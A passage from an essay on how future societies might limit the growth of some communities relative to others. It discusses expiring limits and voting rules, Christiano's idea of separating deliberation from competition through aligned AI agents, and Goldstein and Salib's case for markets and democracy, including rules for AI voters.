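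### Limits that expire

If limits expire unless people renew them, as MacAskill suggests for other commitments, the voting rule matters a great deal. The tenth community has 64% of the people, so it can end the limit whenever it likes if each person has one vote, but it cannot do so alone if each of the ten communities has one vote.

Requiring a majority of both people and communities doesn't remove the bias, because whoever chooses the default decides what happens when the two majorities disagree. If renewing the limit needs both majorities, the tenth community can block renewal and the limit lapses. If repealing the limit needs both, the other nine can block repeal and the limit stays.

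Whether a limit should expire by default depends on how much damage a lapse could do. If one community grows one percentage point faster than another, ten years without a limit changes the ratio between them by about 10%, and people have time to notice, argue and restore the limit. If uploads double every day, even a ten-day lapse could be too long. It therefore makes sense for limits on human communities to lapse unless people renew them, and for limits on rapid copying to continue unless people repeal them.

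Communities will also try to strengthen their position before each vote. A base date for votes would reduce this, but people born since then would have no say in a rule that binds them, at least until the next review. Knight's view that liberals can't let one generation restrict another's prospects applies here too.

### Separating deliberation from competition

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way to protect people's values that might not need limits on growth. He separates deliberation, which includes thinking, learning and resolving disagreements about what we want, from competition, which includes making money, building infrastructure, campaigning and fighting. People who compete tend to adopt whatever habits and beliefs help them win. He wants the outcome of deliberation to depend as little as possible on who is winning the competition.

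One way to give people time to think is to pause competition. But a full pause would have to stop any economic activity that might give someone an advantage later, which would be very hard to enforce. Christiano's alternative is to let competition and thinking continue separately. Suppose Alice and Bob each have AI systems that reliably do what they intend. The AIs earn money, build defences and gather resources for them, while Alice and Bob take as long as they like to decide what they want. They then tell their AIs how to use what they have gathered.

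If this works, a community's growth no longer depends on its values. A village that loves music and another that loves conquest could have equally capable AIs working for them. In the share formula, g1 would equal g2, so their shares would stay constant.

But the method suits only values that can be satisfied later. Better AIs could raise both Hazel's and Rowan's returns, but if Rowan wants festivals and schools now, it will still reinvest less than Hazel. Equally capable AIs would also preserve any inequality at the start, so the initial allocation would matter as much as before.

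Christiano doesn't claim that his proposal is neutral. He notes that people who simply want something from Earth to spread across the universe benefit when competition shapes values, so they would lose if it stopped. Rules against manipulation would also disadvantage whoever is best at persuasion. It is hard to decide what such rules should forbid, because talking to others is both an important part of deliberation and a way to gain power over them.

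Christiano is also uneasy about losing the discipline of competition. A community that reasons badly usually falls behind, but under his proposal it would keep its resources and might spend them on something nobody wants. Wei Dai thinks this danger is much greater. He suspects that people reason as well as they do only because competition spread better habits of thought, often by conquest, and he guessed that bad deliberation could lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano's guess was closer to a fifth. Neither had much evidence, and Dai acknowledged this about the far future. His worry is a real objection to strict limits on growth, because they would protect a community's mistakes too.

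In discussing space, Christiano guessed that each year of delay reduces the future's value by about a billionth, so he saw little reason to hurry before reaching agreements. At that rate, a thousand years of talking would reduce it by about a millionth.

### Markets and democracy instead of special limits

Goldstein and Salib would rather rely on ordinary liberal institutions than design new ones for the far future, partly because they think planners don't know enough. People can't explain much of what they want, and it becomes clear only when they choose between real options at real prices. A committee that fixed each community's land for a million years would have to guess at those wants.

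Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy's great advantage is that it corrects mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing the best policy in advance, and the losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib think this becomes more valuable as the future becomes less predictable. This is a good argument against permanent limits on growth, but not against a democracy adopting a temporary limit, seeing what happens and changing it.

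They are more suspicious of the "long reflection", Toby Ord and MacAskill's proposal that humanity spend perhaps centuries thinking carefully before doing anything irreversible. An economy growing 3% a year is about 360 times larger after 200 years, so they ask whether a society could postpone radical change for that long without also blocking growth. They worry that the policy would require bans on space settlement and AI development. This is a fair objection to centuries of delay, but it has less force against a short delay on departures from the solar system, which would leave Earth's economy free to grow.

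Liberal institutions aren't neutral about growth either. Goldstein and Salib say that their view strongly favours futures with far more people who are far richer. A community that wants a small population and a quiet life could live under such institutions, but it would be a minority in a society that welcomed growth.

Goldstein and Salib are confident that errors can be corrected, but this depends on who the voters are. When the tenth community has 64% of the votes, most voters won't regard its growth as a mistake. Goldstein and Salib also hope that open debate will spread better moral views, because a group that cuts itself off to avoid uncomfortable truths will fall behind. They add that open exchange must favour truth over ideas that are merely good at spreading. But a community that grows through births can outgrow the others without taking part in open debate or holding truer views.

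Kymlicka gives a reason not to leave the matter to elections. Majority rule and free movement can let one group overwhelm another without violating anyone's individual rights. He therefore wants protections for minorities alongside the usual liberties, with neither taking priority. He also wants minority governments to respect their own members' basic rights, because local leaders can be as oppressive as distant ones.

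Goldstein and Salib accept a similar principle for AI voters. Besides limits on AI reproduction, they suggest requiring random variation in the political views of new AIs, or requiring their makers to give them basic liberal values. Requiring liberal values isn't neutral, but they defend it as a way to keep democracy working. Anyone who supports that requirement can't reject a land limit merely because it isn't neutral, but can still argue that the limit would make people poorer, or that a government powerful enough to enforce it would be more dangerous than the growth it prevented.
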